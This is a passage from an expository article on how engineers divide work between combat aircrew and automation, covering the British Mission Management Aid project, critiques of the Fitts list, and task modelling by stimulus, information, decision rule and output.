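# Dividing work between aircrew and an automated mission aid by modelling their tasks

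## The cockpit aid and the work to be divided

Allocation of function is the step in system design where engineers decide what people will do, what machines will do and what the two will share. This decision became harder for combat aircraft during the 1980s, because onboard computers could by then keep track of fuel, time, route and enemy defences, work that pilots and navigators had done largely in their heads. The standard method compares people with machines, function by function, and gives each function to whichever does it better. Between 1988 and about 1993, engineers on a British research project, the Mission Management Aid (MMA), instead split the crew's work into small tasks and described each one by the event that starts it, the information it needs, the rule for deciding and the result. They used these descriptions to work out how to divide the work between the crew and the aid.

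The MMA was an experimental cockpit computer. It combined the data from the aircraft's sensors, assessed the danger, planned routes and advised the pilot. When the project closed, it still ran only on workstations on the ground.

### One pilot and too much to follow

The Tornado, then the RAF's main strike aircraft, had a navigator who sat behind the pilot and did much of the planning and checking. The next attack aircraft might have only one seat, which would make the pilot's job harder. NATO's advisory group for aerospace research already considered automation essential if a pilot flying low and fast, at night and in any weather, was to control the flight path and also deal with threats (AGARD, 1988).

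Harvey Pipe of GEC Sensors, one of the firms behind the MMA, gave a further reason in AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of an Edinburgh symposium. NATO understood the war it had expected to fight in Europe and had good data on the ground and the enemy there, but it had little data on other places. Aircraft would have to receive fresh intelligence in flight, so planning that crews used to finish before take-off would continue in the cockpit, perhaps with only one person to do it. An AGARD working group on mission planning also noted growing interest in computers that could re-plan a mission in the air. It expected the experience of Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, to increase demand for better planning systems.

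Fighters then in development combined radar with infrared search equipment and other sources. Barrie, Moxon and Warwick, in *How intelligent is the combat cockpit going to become?*, pointed out that the extra data could add to an already heavy workload. Pilots wanted situational awareness, which C.P. Gibson and A.J. Garrett of the MMA team defined, in AGARD's *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*, as the pilot's overall appreciation of his current "world". It includes the state of the aircraft, the state of the mission and the pilot's own condition. Gibson and Garrett admitted that it is hard to measure and that even the pilot can rarely predict when it will fail. They also thought that the design process was often as much at fault as the pilot when a sophisticated system disappointed its users and the pilot got the blame.

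Irving Statler, who headed aerospace human factors research at NASA's Ames centre, agreed in his technical evaluation of the Edinburgh AGARD symposium that pilots needed help, but he doubted that the MMA would provide it. He argued that pilots predict and plan all the time, so a computer that proposes its own plan gives them the extra job of comparing it with theirs. The comparison is hardest when pilot and machine start from different pictures of the situation. He also doubted that a designer could know in advance which data a pilot would need after a sudden change. Pipe had written that evaluation was already showing better awareness and survivability, but he gave no measurements.

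A pilot has little reason to repeat a fuel calculation that the machine has always got right, but has more reason to check a proposed route past a missile site. Whether an aid saves effort therefore depends on which tasks it takes over.

Concern about overload continued after the project ended. Helen Dudfield of Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency later told FlightGlobal that pilots were moving from only flying to also managing information (*Increasing volumes of data means pilots must be helped to make decisions*). For teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich expect AI to support the human operators at every step of planning and decision-making (*Human system integration in future AI-supported MUM-T mission management*).

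### The project and its machine

British Aerospace, Ferranti, GEC Avionics, GEC Sensors and Smiths Industries set up the MMA in 1988 as a five-year joint venture with the Ministry of Defence's Royal Aerospace Establishment at Farnborough, which became part of the Defence Research Agency before the project ended. J.P. Powell and B.H. Adams had already presented a paper on a "Mission Management Aid" at a NATO avionics meeting in Norway in 1986. By 1990 the team had fifteen members. Three had a substantial background in human factors, and one had flown fast jets for thousands of hours.

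The partners planned three phases. The team would first establish what such an aid had to do and whether it was feasible. It would then prove the techniques by rapid prototyping, which means writing quick working versions of the software and revising them, and draw up functional specifications. The last phase was to be a "Mission Capable Simulation", a real-time simulator in which operational aircrew could fly with the aid under realistic pressure. In late 1992 the team was still working on a proof-of-concept version, and the simulator was yet to come. Nine aircrew assessed the workstation version just before the project closed, so their verdict is based on a scripted demonstration.

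The team chose ground attack for the prototype because it would exercise most of what the MMA was supposed to do. The simulated missions covered a 100 by 200 kilometre area of central Europe. Small groups of aircraft would attack airfields and other targets, using their own radars as little as possible to avoid detection. They would follow a plan that covered every stage of the flight to the target and back.

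Other countries had similar programmes. The United States had the Pilot's Associate and France had the Copilote Electronique, both for combat aircraft. The University of the Armed Forces in Munich and the Dornier company were developing CASSY, a cockpit assistant for civil instrument flying.

The MMA had four main parts, and an example with a single threat shows how they fitted together. Suppose a mobile missile battery is near the planned route. The aircraft's radar warning receiver has picked up a signal from it, and another aircraft reported something in the same area a few minutes earlier.

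*Sensor fusion* came first. The software aligned reports that differed in accuracy, timing and frame of reference, and merged those that seemed to concern the same object into one track with a confidence interval. It then used radar or infrared signatures and stored intelligence to identify the object. The result was the "Alpha scene", a list of all objects detected outside the aircraft, with their positions, velocities and probable identities.

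*Situation assessment* turned that list into the "Beta scene". The software set aside the known friendly objects and gave each remaining object a threat value based on what it was and its relation to the aircraft. The battery now had a place in a ranked list. According to Gibson and Garrett's account to AGARD, the Beta scene masked the uncertainty attached to the original reports.

*Dynamic planning* used the ranked list and the mission's aims to build complete plans. For the battery, the software estimated how its activity would rise as the aircraft came nearer, from general surveillance through acquisition and tracking to radar illumination shortly before a launch. It allowed for the battery's reaction time and for hills that would hide the aircraft. The planner added up such profiles for all the threats along a possible route to measure the danger, then weighed this against the penalty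 for leaving the original route. Pipe told AGARD that the planner minimised penalties in a worst-case scenario. The plans also covered weapons and countermeasures, and the software revised them as the situation changed.

The *man-machine interface* managed the displays and ranked messages by the pilot's current objective. Pilots could accept all or part of a plan, call up the alternatives, or trace advice back to the raw sensor data. The team developed the interface alongside the other three parts so that the pilot's needs could shape the rest of the design.

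In Pipe's scheme, the MMA stood below the pilot and above the computers that ran the aircraft's separate systems. If it failed or the enemy damaged it, the pilot should still be able to control the remaining equipment directly.

### Four things a pilot manages

To divide the tasks, the engineers first found out how experienced people did them, a process called knowledge elicitation. They held long discussions with an RAF evaluation unit at Boscombe Down, British Aerospace's flight operations staff at Warton, and the RAF stations at Marham and Coltishall. The team had learned early that experts gave coherent answers only to well-defined questions. The engineers used the crews' descriptions to identify four management functions that run through an attack mission.

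Position management means knowing where the aircraft is, where it has to go and how to get there. Finding the way there is the difficult part, because the pilot has to consider terrain, masts and other structures, enemy defences and zones that the aircraft must not enter. The pilot also has to notice when the planned route is about to become unusable, find other routes and judge between them. An extra problem for the MMA was how to tell the pilot about a re-route without getting in the way.

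Time management mostly means reaching the target and the waypoints (the fixed points that make up the route) when the plan requires. This includes checking whether the aircraft can still make its time on target and dealing with any change headquarters makes to that time. The function also covers tasks due at set times, such as updating the codes in the equipment that identifies the aircraft to friendly forces so that they don't shoot at it.

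The pilot mainly needs to know whether there is enough fuel to finish the mission and land with the required reserve, but also checks that the tanks are feeding in the right order and at the right rate. Crews have their own terms for fuel quantities. The project related "bingo fuel" to predicted use, and used "combat fuel" for the contingency margin and "chicken fuel" for the amount needed to get home. If fuel runs low, the pilot must choose between flying a more economical profile, refuelling from a tanker and diverting to another airfield.

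The fourth function is electronic warfare management, which covers watching for threats in the air and on the ground and countering them. The pilot has to identify the threats, judge which matters most, and decide whether to turn away, fly lower, or release chaff and flares to confuse a missile's guidance. The engineers had to decide how much of the threat picture to show, in what order, and how the pilot could query it.

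These functions depend on one another. In the project's test mission, an order arrived to reach the target three minutes late, and the MMA proposed flying an orbit to lose the time. An orbit burns fuel and keeps the aircraft in the same area for longer, which is acceptable over friendly territory but dangerous beyond it. The engineers knew how strongly the functions were linked but still studied the tasks of each in isolation. This made the analysis manageable, but they then had to restore the links through the information that one task passes to another.

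Much of fuel and time management is arithmetic on quantities the aircraft can measure, whereas choosing a route or a response to a threat depends on what an enemy may do next. The aircrew in the trial were much more willing to leave fuel and time management to the machine.

### Task, authority and responsibility

A function is something the whole system must achieve, whether a person or a machine does the work. The aircraft needs fuel management, for example, with or without an MMA. A task is a piece of work within a function, with a goal, a recognisable start and a result, such as working out whether the aircraft can reach the next waypoint on time within its speed and fuel limits. The distinction matters because few functions can be given entirely to the crew or the computer. When fuel runs low, the computer can predict the shortage and list the airfields within range, while the pilot decides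 whether to give up the mission.

Performing a task is also different from being responsible for it, which here means being answerable for the result. When the test aircraft crossed into hostile territory, the MMA switched the identification equipment to standby, but the pilot, as commander of the aircraft, would still have had to answer for an error. Pipe described the pilot to AGARD as "the ultimate decision maker", who could delegate tasks to the MMA. Delegating a task in this way does not transfer responsibility for it. Writers on the project sometimes wrote of the machine "taking responsibility" for tasks when they meant that it would carry them out.

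Holding the pilot answerable is a weak safeguard if the pilot cannot tell what the machine has done or on what basis. Gibson and Garrett noted in their AGARD paper that if tasks can pass back and forth during a flight, the pilot has to remember who is doing what, ideally without extra mental load. In the Beta scene, a pilot who approves a route from a ranked list of threats is answerable for a choice based on data from which the software has already removed the signs of uncertainty. The pilot could consult the raw reports, but that takes time.

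The third separate term is a machine's authority level, which is how far it may act on a task without telling or asking the crew. At the low end it gives advice, as the MMA did when it displayed a new route that the pilot could accept or reject. At the high end it acts, as in the "reflex" response designed for attacks that the pilot could not deal with or had no time to deal with. The MMA could then release countermeasures and, ultimately, manoeuvre the aircraft.

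Gibson and Garrett wanted the MMA to be an aid and not a manager, advising the pilot unless the situation dictated otherwise. That exception is large, because it covers the moments when the aircraft is most likely to be lost. They also conceded in their AGARD paper that a pilot will sometimes be too busy to evaluate a proposal from the MMA, or will lack information that the machine holds. If the pilot then presses "accept", the machine has in effect made the decision, even though the pilot keeps the formal authority.

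## The standard method of allocating functions and its limits

Aerospace and nuclear engineers had a standard method of dividing work between people and machines long before the MMA team began describing tasks one by one. Designers analyse the mission, list the functions, compare how well people and machines perform each one, and assign it accordingly. They then check whether the crew can handle the workload and revise the assignments if not.

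Military customers expect contractors to do something like this. NATO's standardisation agreement STANAG 3994, whose current edition is *Application of Human Engineering to Advanced Aircrew Systems* (2007), sets criteria for human engineering (fitting equipment to the people who operate it) in the design, development and evaluation of cockpits. American military requirements describe the procedure in more detail. A contractor must identify and describe the functions, then work out how best to allocate them to personnel, hardware, software or some combination. It must also estimate the workload, accuracy, speed and delay expected of each operator, make comparable estimates for the equipment, and use both in the first allocation. The contractor has to find the figures for these estimates, which is the hard part of the procedure.

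Fuel management on a single-seat attack aircraft is a fair test of the method because it looks like the easiest function to hand over. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop in Germany, mentions a British Tornado pilot who arrived sceptical about electronic crew members. He left thinking that one could save his life by guiding him home when he was short of fuel after a strike. Suppose the pilot of the single-seat aircraft is in that situation. The aircraft flew an extra orbit because headquarters delayed the attack, and the tanker it was due to meet on the way home has withdrawn.

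### From the mission to a list of functions

In the same proceedings, Terry Emerson and John Reising of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base described how cockpit design usually starts. Designers examine in detail how the customer means to use the aircraft, then list in sequence every operation it must perform, including each crew member's tasks. For fuel, the operations might be to measure the contents of the tanks, move fuel between them, predict how much will remain at each waypoint, compare that with the reserve, and choose a remedy if it falls short. Designers may also analyse the decisions that arise. This should tell them what information the crew needs, though Emerson and Reising thought it would work only if users were heavily involved.

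The quality of such a list depends on the mission analysed. An analysis of an attack that goes to plan will include the measurements and predictions but may well omit the tanker that leaves early. The list can also include solutions, since, as Emerson and Reising admitted, the line between defining the problem and developing a solution is often vague. An entry such as "display fuel remaining" already assumes a person who will look at the display, so the allocation is partly decided before anyone has compared the options. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, noted that engineers may be able to break the same system into functions in more than one way.

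One answer is to build the list twice, from the top down and from the bottom up, and compare the results. *An exploration of function analysis and function allocation*, a study of airline flying, did this and found that the two sets of functions were comparable for the lift-off part of take-off. However, lift-off is short and much the same every time, so the match is weak evidence that the two lists would agree for an attack mission. The other answer is to repeat the allocation as the design becomes more detailed. GEIA's *Human Engineering*, an American industry guideline, takes this approach, starting from a baseline mission scenario. Designers can add the missing tanker in a later round, but only if someone thinks of it.

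Designers also have to decide whether the pilot is part of the system. MacLeod and Taylor (1994) noticed that STANAG 3994 did not define "system", although its other definitions strongly implied that the human was an integral part of one. The list of functions can include "get home with the reserve intact", which pilot and aircraft achieve together, only if the pilot is part of the system. Otherwise the list covers only what the fuel equipment does, and the pilot's part is left out before the comparison begins.

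### Comparing people with machines

The best-known tool for the comparison comes from a report on air traffic control that the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 with nine co-authors. Among its 84 pages is a list of eleven statements. Six concern things that people seemed to do better than the machines of the day, and five concern things that machines seemed to do better than people. Engineers call it the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Its complete wording appears in the defence of the list by de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Read literally, five of the entries divide fuel management like this:

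| Part of managing fuel | Entry in the 1951 list | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the fuel left at each waypoint | Machines are better at deductive reasoning, including computation | Computer |
| Check the tanks every few seconds for two hours | Machines are better at repetitive, routine tasks | Computer |
| Recall which airfields can take the aircraft | People are better at storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Pilot |
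| Find another way home when the tanker has gone | People are better at improvising and using flexible procedures | Pilot |
| Weigh the target against the fuel reserve | People are better at exercising judgement | Pilot |

The entry on memory is out of date, since any navigation computer of the MMA's generation could hold a file of airfields. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later, and designers can correct the list. But no correction changes the fact that the table gives clear answers only because it splits fuel management into parts. When applied to fuel management as a whole, the list favours both the pilot and the computer.

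In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to the concept of comparing people with machines, though he accepted that the facts in the various lists were correct. Practitioners were already complaining that ten years of work had brought them no closer to a systematic method. To compare a pilot with a computer, an engineer must describe the pilot's work in terms that also fit a computer, such as speed, accuracy and storage. Once the description is exact enough, somebody can build a machine that meets it and outperforms the pilot. Jordan wrote that if people are comparable to machines, then "we do not really need" them any more.

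Jordan held that people and machines are complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should work out how each can make up for the other. In the fuel example, the computer cannot predict consumption without information about how hard the pilot intends to fly, and the pilot cannot choose a way home without knowing how far the prediction might be wrong. Comparing how well each one predicts would miss both needs. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related criticism that human engineering tried from the beginning to use training, design and automation to make people perform as reliably as the machines with which engineers compared them.

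De Winter and Dodou think Jordan's paradox is false because the list credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. The 1951 report stated, for instance, that no machine had managed inductive reasoning. But this defence makes the pilot's role depend on what engineers cannot yet build, and de Winter and Dodou acknowledged that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers. Fitts had seen the difficulty by 1962, when he wrote that if engineers could not match a human ability, this showed only how little psychologists understood it. He also admitted that he had fallen into a trap by making a list.

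Their complaint about complementarity is stronger. They point out that it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute theories of this type, and that a designer cannot tell from them whether to automate a function. For example, a designer who knows what the pilot and computer need from each other still has to decide which of them picks the airfield.

The list also omits the arrangement that most cockpits use, a person advised by a machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. It includes correlation neglect, the human error of treating overlapping pieces of information as independent. Suppose that "enough fuel" and "not enough" are equally likely initially, and that a gauge indicates the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Two independent gauges will both be right in 64 cases out of 100 and both wrong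 in 4, so when they agree they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94 per cent of the time. If the pilot reads one gauge and the computer bases its advice on the same one, the true figure is still 80 per cent, but a pilot who overlooks the overlap will feel 94 per cent sure.

When the overlap is severe, the aided person in this model never outperforms both the unaided person and the machine alone, and the machine should decide alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. With less overlap, the aided person remains the best choice until the machine exceeds human ability by some margin. Training or displays that separate new information from repeated information increase that margin. This result comes from mathematics rather than a trial with pilots, but it makes Jordan's idea more precise by showing that the pair's performance depends on how much information each has that the other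 lacks, which a ranking of their separate abilities leaves out.

Designers who accept the comparison still need figures for it. Harold Price, who co-wrote the 1983 nuclear guide, said in 1985 that allocation methods depended on large amounts of human performance data which engineers could calibrate to the conditions of a new design. "Such data do not now exist," he added, "and they probably never will." Jamieson and Skraaning quote this in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and find that the data are still largely missing more than 65 years after the Fitts list. They note that only four of the 18 experiments in one widely discussed meta-analysis of automation had participants who were not students.

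For the attack aircraft, the designers would want to know how accurately a tired pilot estimates fuel at low level, at night and under threat, in a cockpit that does not exist yet. Without that information, they can only rank the pilot and the computer against each other. They will be fairly sure that the computer predicts better, but they won't know whether either is good enough to get the aircraft home.

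De Winter and Dodou accept the lack of numbers because they want a general theory and think that precision reduces generality. They cite a model that calculates a car driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, and doubt that its exact figures hold outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, like Jordan, suspect that the concepts are at fault. They would rather build prototypes and test them with experienced operators in realistic simulators. This suits a cockpit designer better because the figures come from the cockpit being designed, but they are available only once there is a prototype to test.

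### Rules for assigning functions

Pulliam and colleagues tried to make allocation systematic by settling the clear cases before comparing people with machines. A function must go to a machine if regulations require it, if the environment is too hostile for people, or if the system has to react faster than a person can. It must go to a person if it involves developing strategies, detecting patterns or trends, or deciding what events mean and how much they matter. Designers also check whether each choice is technically and economically feasible. They apply these steps to the whole system, then to its subsystems, then to parts of those. Any remaining function goes to whichever would perform it better, the person or the machine. Cost can change the result, and so can what the guide calls cognitive support, meaning whether operators have what they need to understand and think about the process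 they control.

On the attack aircraft, keeping the tanks in balance during hard manoeuvres might need faster reactions than a pilot has, in which case the computer must do it. Weighing the target against the fuel reserve requires a value judgement, so the pilot must do that. Fuel prediction goes to the computer because it performs the task better. Software could also rank the airfields by distance, weather and nearby threats, but somebody would have to keep the data current for every theatre of war. Since the pilot is already on board, it is cheaper to have him choose the airfield, as long as the designers ignore the demands on his attention. Under the criterion of cognitive support, however, he must also be involved in fuel prediction, because he cannot choose an airfield sensibly without following the predictions.

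The rule about trends goes wrong here. A slow leak shows up as a growing gap between predicted and measured fuel, and a computer will probably notice it before a busy pilot does. Pulliam and colleagues took a task that humans did better than machines at the time and required that humans do it, so their rules went out of date as quickly as the entries in the Fitts list. They insisted that the rules were only aids, and that the decisions should be left to the judgement of a team with at least one human factors engineer and one engineer who knew the type of equipment. Two competent teams could therefore follow every step and still divide the work in the same cockpit differently, though their written records would show where their decisions differed.

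Rules like these can still leave people with whatever the machine does not take. A late step in the nuclear procedure is to specify the "residual role of man", and Pulliam and colleagues had seen designers automate as much as they could afford without asking whether they should. In the fuel example, the pilot is left to watch the computer and take over when a sensor fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them, and examined the usual practice of leaving the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. When the sensor failed, our pilot would have to do the hardest fuel calculation of the flight after doing none for an hour.

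Fitts and his colleagues had foreseen this, as de Winter and Dodou point out in their defence. In the 1951 report, Fitts's group urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and even proposed that machines should monitor people. They also predicted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some skill in manual control. But engineers copied the report's eleven statements, which include none of this.

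Pulliam and colleagues added a safeguard to the procedure. After the provisional assignment, the team asks whether the operator's job is coherent, whether it fits a reasonable structure of authority, and whether the operator will feel supported and important. These questions should rule out a job that consists of waiting for a fuel sensor to fail.

Skills fade over a longer period than a design review covers, so even a good review may miss the loss. *The generative paradox* (2026), which is about people who work with AI, proposes that designers treat the ability people keep or lose as an outcome of the allocation. It also warns against measuring that ability with a single score, since a person may understand a result reached with AI but be unable to reconstruct it. A pilot might understand all of the computer's advice on a diversion and still be unable to plan one. His squadron would have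 to switch the computer off occasionally to find out whether he could plan one without it.

### Checking the workload and revising

After assigning the functions, designers estimate whether the crew has time for its share. Suppose the pilot has 60 seconds before the next turn and needs 20 seconds to fly the aircraft and watch the terrain, 15 to read the threat display, 20 to talk to headquarters and 15 to compare three airfields. That makes 70 seconds of work, or 117 per cent of the time available. If the designers give the airfield comparison to the computer, the total falls to 55 seconds, or 92 per cent, and the allocation passes.

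It passes because the designers have counted only the tasks on their list. The pilot still has to read the computer's recommendation and check whether it allows for last night's raid on one of the airfields. If this takes 10 seconds, his total rises to 65 seconds, or 108 per cent, and handing over a 15-second task has saved only 5 seconds. The method allows designers to count such coordination work, and researchers later developed measures for it, but a designer who is thinking about which functions to hand over has no particular reason to look for it.

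Revision is supposed to catch errors like this, and in some industries it has. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of the car, whose controls took about 30 years, from the first sales in the 1880s to the 1920s, to settle into nearly their present form without the help of human factors specialists. During that time, several hundred manufacturers produced thousands of models. Designers could road-test a new design within 6 to 18 months, and they drove cars themselves.

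Combat aircraft allow far fewer attempts than this. Dearden, in *Allocation of Function in early systems design*, a project for BAE Systems, observed that many years can pass and millions of pounds can be spent between a design decision and the first chance to evaluate it in a simulation or prototype. By then, the early choices may be difficult to undo. If the designers learn in year eight that pilots do not trust the fuel computer, they are more likely to change the training course than to divide the work differently.

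The obvious remedy is to test earlier. *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* (Beevis and Essens, 1997) reports on a workshop about improving allocation of function. Its most practical conclusion was that designers should test their decisions as early as possible, using computer simulation, rapid prototyping, or simulators that reproduce part of the job or put a person in the loop. The MMA partners had planned their own project in much the same way.

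### The charge that the method is a fiction

In 1993 Robert Fuld criticized formal allocation as a fiction in the first issue of the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. He had tried it in practice and found it a frustrating way to design, yet the major textbooks went on recommending it. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, were not surprised by the criticism, but they worried that nobody answered it, which suggested that the profession agreed with him.

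Earlier findings support Fuld. Some of the people who worked on the 1983 nuclear guide had previously studied American defence projects, whose rules explicitly required designers to allocate functions. They found no case in the literature where designers had allocated control functions systematically across a whole system, and they blamed the lack of an accepted method and of any professional tradition. A 1982 NASA workshop also found no systematic, widely applied way to divide functions between pilots and automation.

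Between 1988 and 1991, while the MMA team was at work, a NATO study group surveyed the human engineering techniques used in different nations and found that those for allocating functions were the weakest class. Beevis and Essens report that the techniques used on actual projects were limited in scope and detail, and that those in the literature had not matured in two decades. Most only ranked people above or below machines, so few analyses were directly connected to system performance.

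The group organised its workshop in response. The participants discussed improvements to existing approaches and many extra factors for designers to consider, but no new technique. They concluded that the basic approach had hardly changed in three decades, and that it was clearly needed because allocation is integral to putting any design together.

These two conclusions are compatible, and together they answer part of Fuld's charge. A finished cockpit divides the work between pilot and computer even if nobody planned the division. The fiction is that designers reach this division by following the procedure. Fuld later called allocation a useful theory but not a practical method, and de Winter and Dodou accept this. They think the Fitts list should be used to explain or predict the allocations engineers have already made, not to guide new ones. They judge it by six criteria for scientific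 theories, including plausibility, simplicity and fit with the facts, and find that it does well. Routine work has mostly gone to machines, while people have mostly kept diagnosis and planning.

This explains why the list has lasted, but it doesn't justify using the list to design a cockpit. Engineers need to know who should choose the airfield, and a theory of what earlier engineers usually did shows only what is customary, which may simply reflect what was cheap to automate at the time.

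Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that the whole family of methods rests on substitution, the false belief that a machine can take over a piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. Automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a better list cannot help. They proposed that designers stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make people and machines work together.

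Automating a task can change the job, leaving the designers' original comparison out of date. When a pilot checked his fuel at every waypoint, the check gave him a number, but it may also have made him think about where he could land. Once a computer does the sums, he loses that prompt and gains the new task of judging whether the computer has assumed the right speed and height. If the predictions prove reliable, his commanders may plan missions with smaller reserves, which makes an error more serious.

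Critics of Dekker and Woods reply that the two have abandoned the engineer. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that designers will not take seriously anyone who gives up a concrete interest in allocation, and Thomas Sheridan, who found that nobody had yet defined human–machine cooperation in useful terms. The objection is strong, because even a computer that cooperates well with its pilot must contain some functions and not others, and a programmer needs to know which. But it does not answer the observation that the work changes, which Pulliam and colleagues had made in 1983 when they wrote that every new system creates some human tasks as it relieves people of others. Designers therefore have to allocate functions and then study the new job afresh.

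Some ergonomists would reform the method by making allocation an explicit and transparent stage early in design, and by involving the people who commission, sponsor, build and use the system. They would base decisions on evidence, discuss them in terms of risk, and revisit them repeatedly using scenarios. For the fuel computer, the team would spend less time on whether the pilot or the computer predicts better and more on what happens if the pilot believes a wrong prediction. A squadron commander and a maintenance engineer might answer that differently from a software designer. However, wider participation does not supply Price's missing data, and a large committee can settle a disagreement by giving the awkward task to the pilot.

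### How nuclear engineers allocate functions now

The most thorough recent review comes from the nuclear industry, where designers have to show a regulator how they divided the functions. The American regulator's guidance for reviewing allocations dates from 2012, and its main technical basis is a literature review from the early 1980s. Proposed rules for advanced reactors would require applicants to submit an allocation that also covers safety features that work without an operator. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) gives the regulatory definition of function allocation as assigning responsibility for accomplishing functions to personnel, to automation or to a combination of them. This definition does not distinguish performing a function from being accountable for it, although only people can be accountable.

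Staff at the regulator searched the literature published since 1983 for a better method. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025) reports that they screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. More than 39 per cent of these offered purely qualitative frameworks and nearly a quarter offered quantitative ones, with mixed approaches in between. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer than the others. These percentages are rough, because the reviewers had to discard any search term that produced over a thousand results and relied on reference lists to recover what this missed. Still, they suggest that much of the field continues to describe divisions of work without measuring them. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, similarly aims to find techniques that give designers more than descriptions of roles.

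Few of the 123 sources mentioned the Fitts list by name, but the regulator's staff found its influence throughout. Most of the frameworks they reviewed grade automation by levels, and nearly all of the sources on keeping people involved reserve decisions for humans and give routine work to machines. The usual reason is that machines lack judgement and expertise. That reason is getting weaker, as the review partly acknowledges when it says that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once considered uniquely human. There may be good reasons to leave a decision to a person who will have to answer for it, even if a machine could make it as well or better, but they are different from the reason Fitts gave.

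The reviewers' example is a burst tube in a steam generator. The reactor should shut down automatically, and the operator shuts it down if it does not. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, closing the main steam valve, stopping the feedwater, and redirecting the auxiliary supply to the other generators. Meanwhile, water circulates naturally over the fuel and cools it without anyone's help. The reviewers suggest that automation could take over some of the steps in the procedure while the operator concentrates on the larger decisions. They can suggest this only because the procedure already lists the separate actions. The single function "respond to a burst tube" would have been as hard to assign as "manage fuel".

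## Describing a task by stimulus, information, decision and output

An attack pilot does much of his work in his head, whereas a reactor operator's written procedure already separates the actions that a machine might take over. The MMA team therefore had to write out the pilot's steps itself. It used its interviews with aircrew to list the questions to be answered in each management function, and built the task descriptions from those. J.M. Davies of British Aerospace explained the method at a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, in a paper that Wright Laboratory published with the proceedings.

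### From interviews to questions

J.R. Catford of GEC Avionics reported in the Wright Laboratory volume from the 1990 workshop that pilots had struggled with open questions about a future system, so the team built prototype displays and controls and asked aircrew to choose between them. A pilot who cannot specify an ideal fuel display can still say which of two he would prefer at low level, but his choice does not show how he would judge a third design that nobody built.

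Jeremy Clare and colleagues, who were designing a decision aid for a future naval helicopter, wrote in the 1994 Wright Laboratory proceedings that an experienced operator is an expert in the present job but has to guess how he would do it with equipment that does not exist yet. His guesses about different parts of the job may be inconsistent. Clare's team proposed combining his knowledge with that of the developers, who know how the components should perform, and of the requirements staff, who know what missions the aircraft is for.

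After visiting the air force and company sites, the MMA engineers analysed each of the four management functions as a set of questions. For position management, for example, they asked when a re-route is about to become necessary and how to assess the alternatives. They started with questions because, Davies reasoned, a machine equipped with them should be able to anticipate when the pilot will need information or action.

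A pilot asks some of these questions in flight, such as whether the fuel will last. These become tasks because they need a new answer whenever circumstances change. The designer has to settle others, such as how the MMA should tell the pilot about a re-route, before the aircraft flies.

This approach also changed the order of the design work, because the task models define the information the pilot needs before authority is allocated between pilot and machine. Catford's diagram of a typical design process puts the allocation first. Catford objected that designers can hardly predict the effect of an allocation until they understand the pilot's information needs.

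### The five parts of a task

One simple task in the test mission was to switch the identification equipment to standby. Davies gives only the event and the result, but the rest is easy to reconstruct. The *goal* is to stop the aircraft transmitting its identity over hostile territory. The *stimulus* is the aircraft crossing a line marked in the plan, and the *information* is the positions of the aircraft and the line. The *decision rule* is to switch the equipment to standby if the aircraft has crossed to the hostile side. The *output* is the change of setting and a message to the pilot.

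Davies described all the tasks as "deterministic, rule based and event driven". Each term limits the kind of work the model can describe.

A deterministic task always produces the same output from the same information. Engineers can therefore replay a case to find out why the machine gave a warning, and pilots can learn what to expect from it. The output can still be wrong, however. M. Gerlach and R. Onken, who worked on the German cockpit assistant CASSY, pointed out in the Wright Laboratory proceedings that a computer with fixed strategies will respond the same way if a situation recurs exactly, but may fail in a situation nobody foresaw.

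A rule-based decision consists of explicit tests, such as "if the speed is above the limit, warn the pilot". Anyone can read and dispute such a test, unlike a pilot's feeling that a leg of the route looks tight. Some decisions are hard to write as explicit tests.

An event-driven task starts only when its stimulus occurs. This works well for a radio message or a line on a map, but many problems build up gradually. If a headwind strengthens a little every minute, the aircraft falls further behind schedule, but no single event triggers the task. The designer has to define one, perhaps by starting the task whenever the predicted arrival slips by ten seconds. A much smaller threshold would start the task almost continuously, while a much larger one would alert the pilot too late to recover the time.

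### Reaching the next waypoint on time

Davies sets out only one task in detail, ACHIEVEMENT_OF_TIME_AT_WAYPOINT. Its goal is to determine whether the aircraft can reach the next waypoint on time within its speed and fuel limits. Davies does not name a stimulus, but a change to the time on target would be an obvious one, since it alters when the aircraft should reach the waypoints before the target. The information is the demanded speed (the speed needed to arrive on time), the speed limit and the predicted rate of fuel use. Other tasks supply all three.

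The decision rule has two tests. If the demanded speed is above the limit, the MMA warns the pilot and starts another task, ADVISE_NEXT_WAYPOINT. Otherwise, it predicts the fuel again, using the demanded speed instead of the planned one, and checks the combat fuel, which is the margin for contingencies. If that margin is below zero, the MMA also warns the pilot and starts ADVISE_NEXT_WAYPOINT.

In an invented example of the rule, the next waypoint is 60 nautical miles away and the speed limit on this leg is 500 knots. The aircraft has 3,000 kg of fuel. It will need 1,800 kg after the waypoint and must land with another 600 kg, which leaves 600 kg for this leg. The combat fuel is the part of that last 600 kg that remains at the waypoint.

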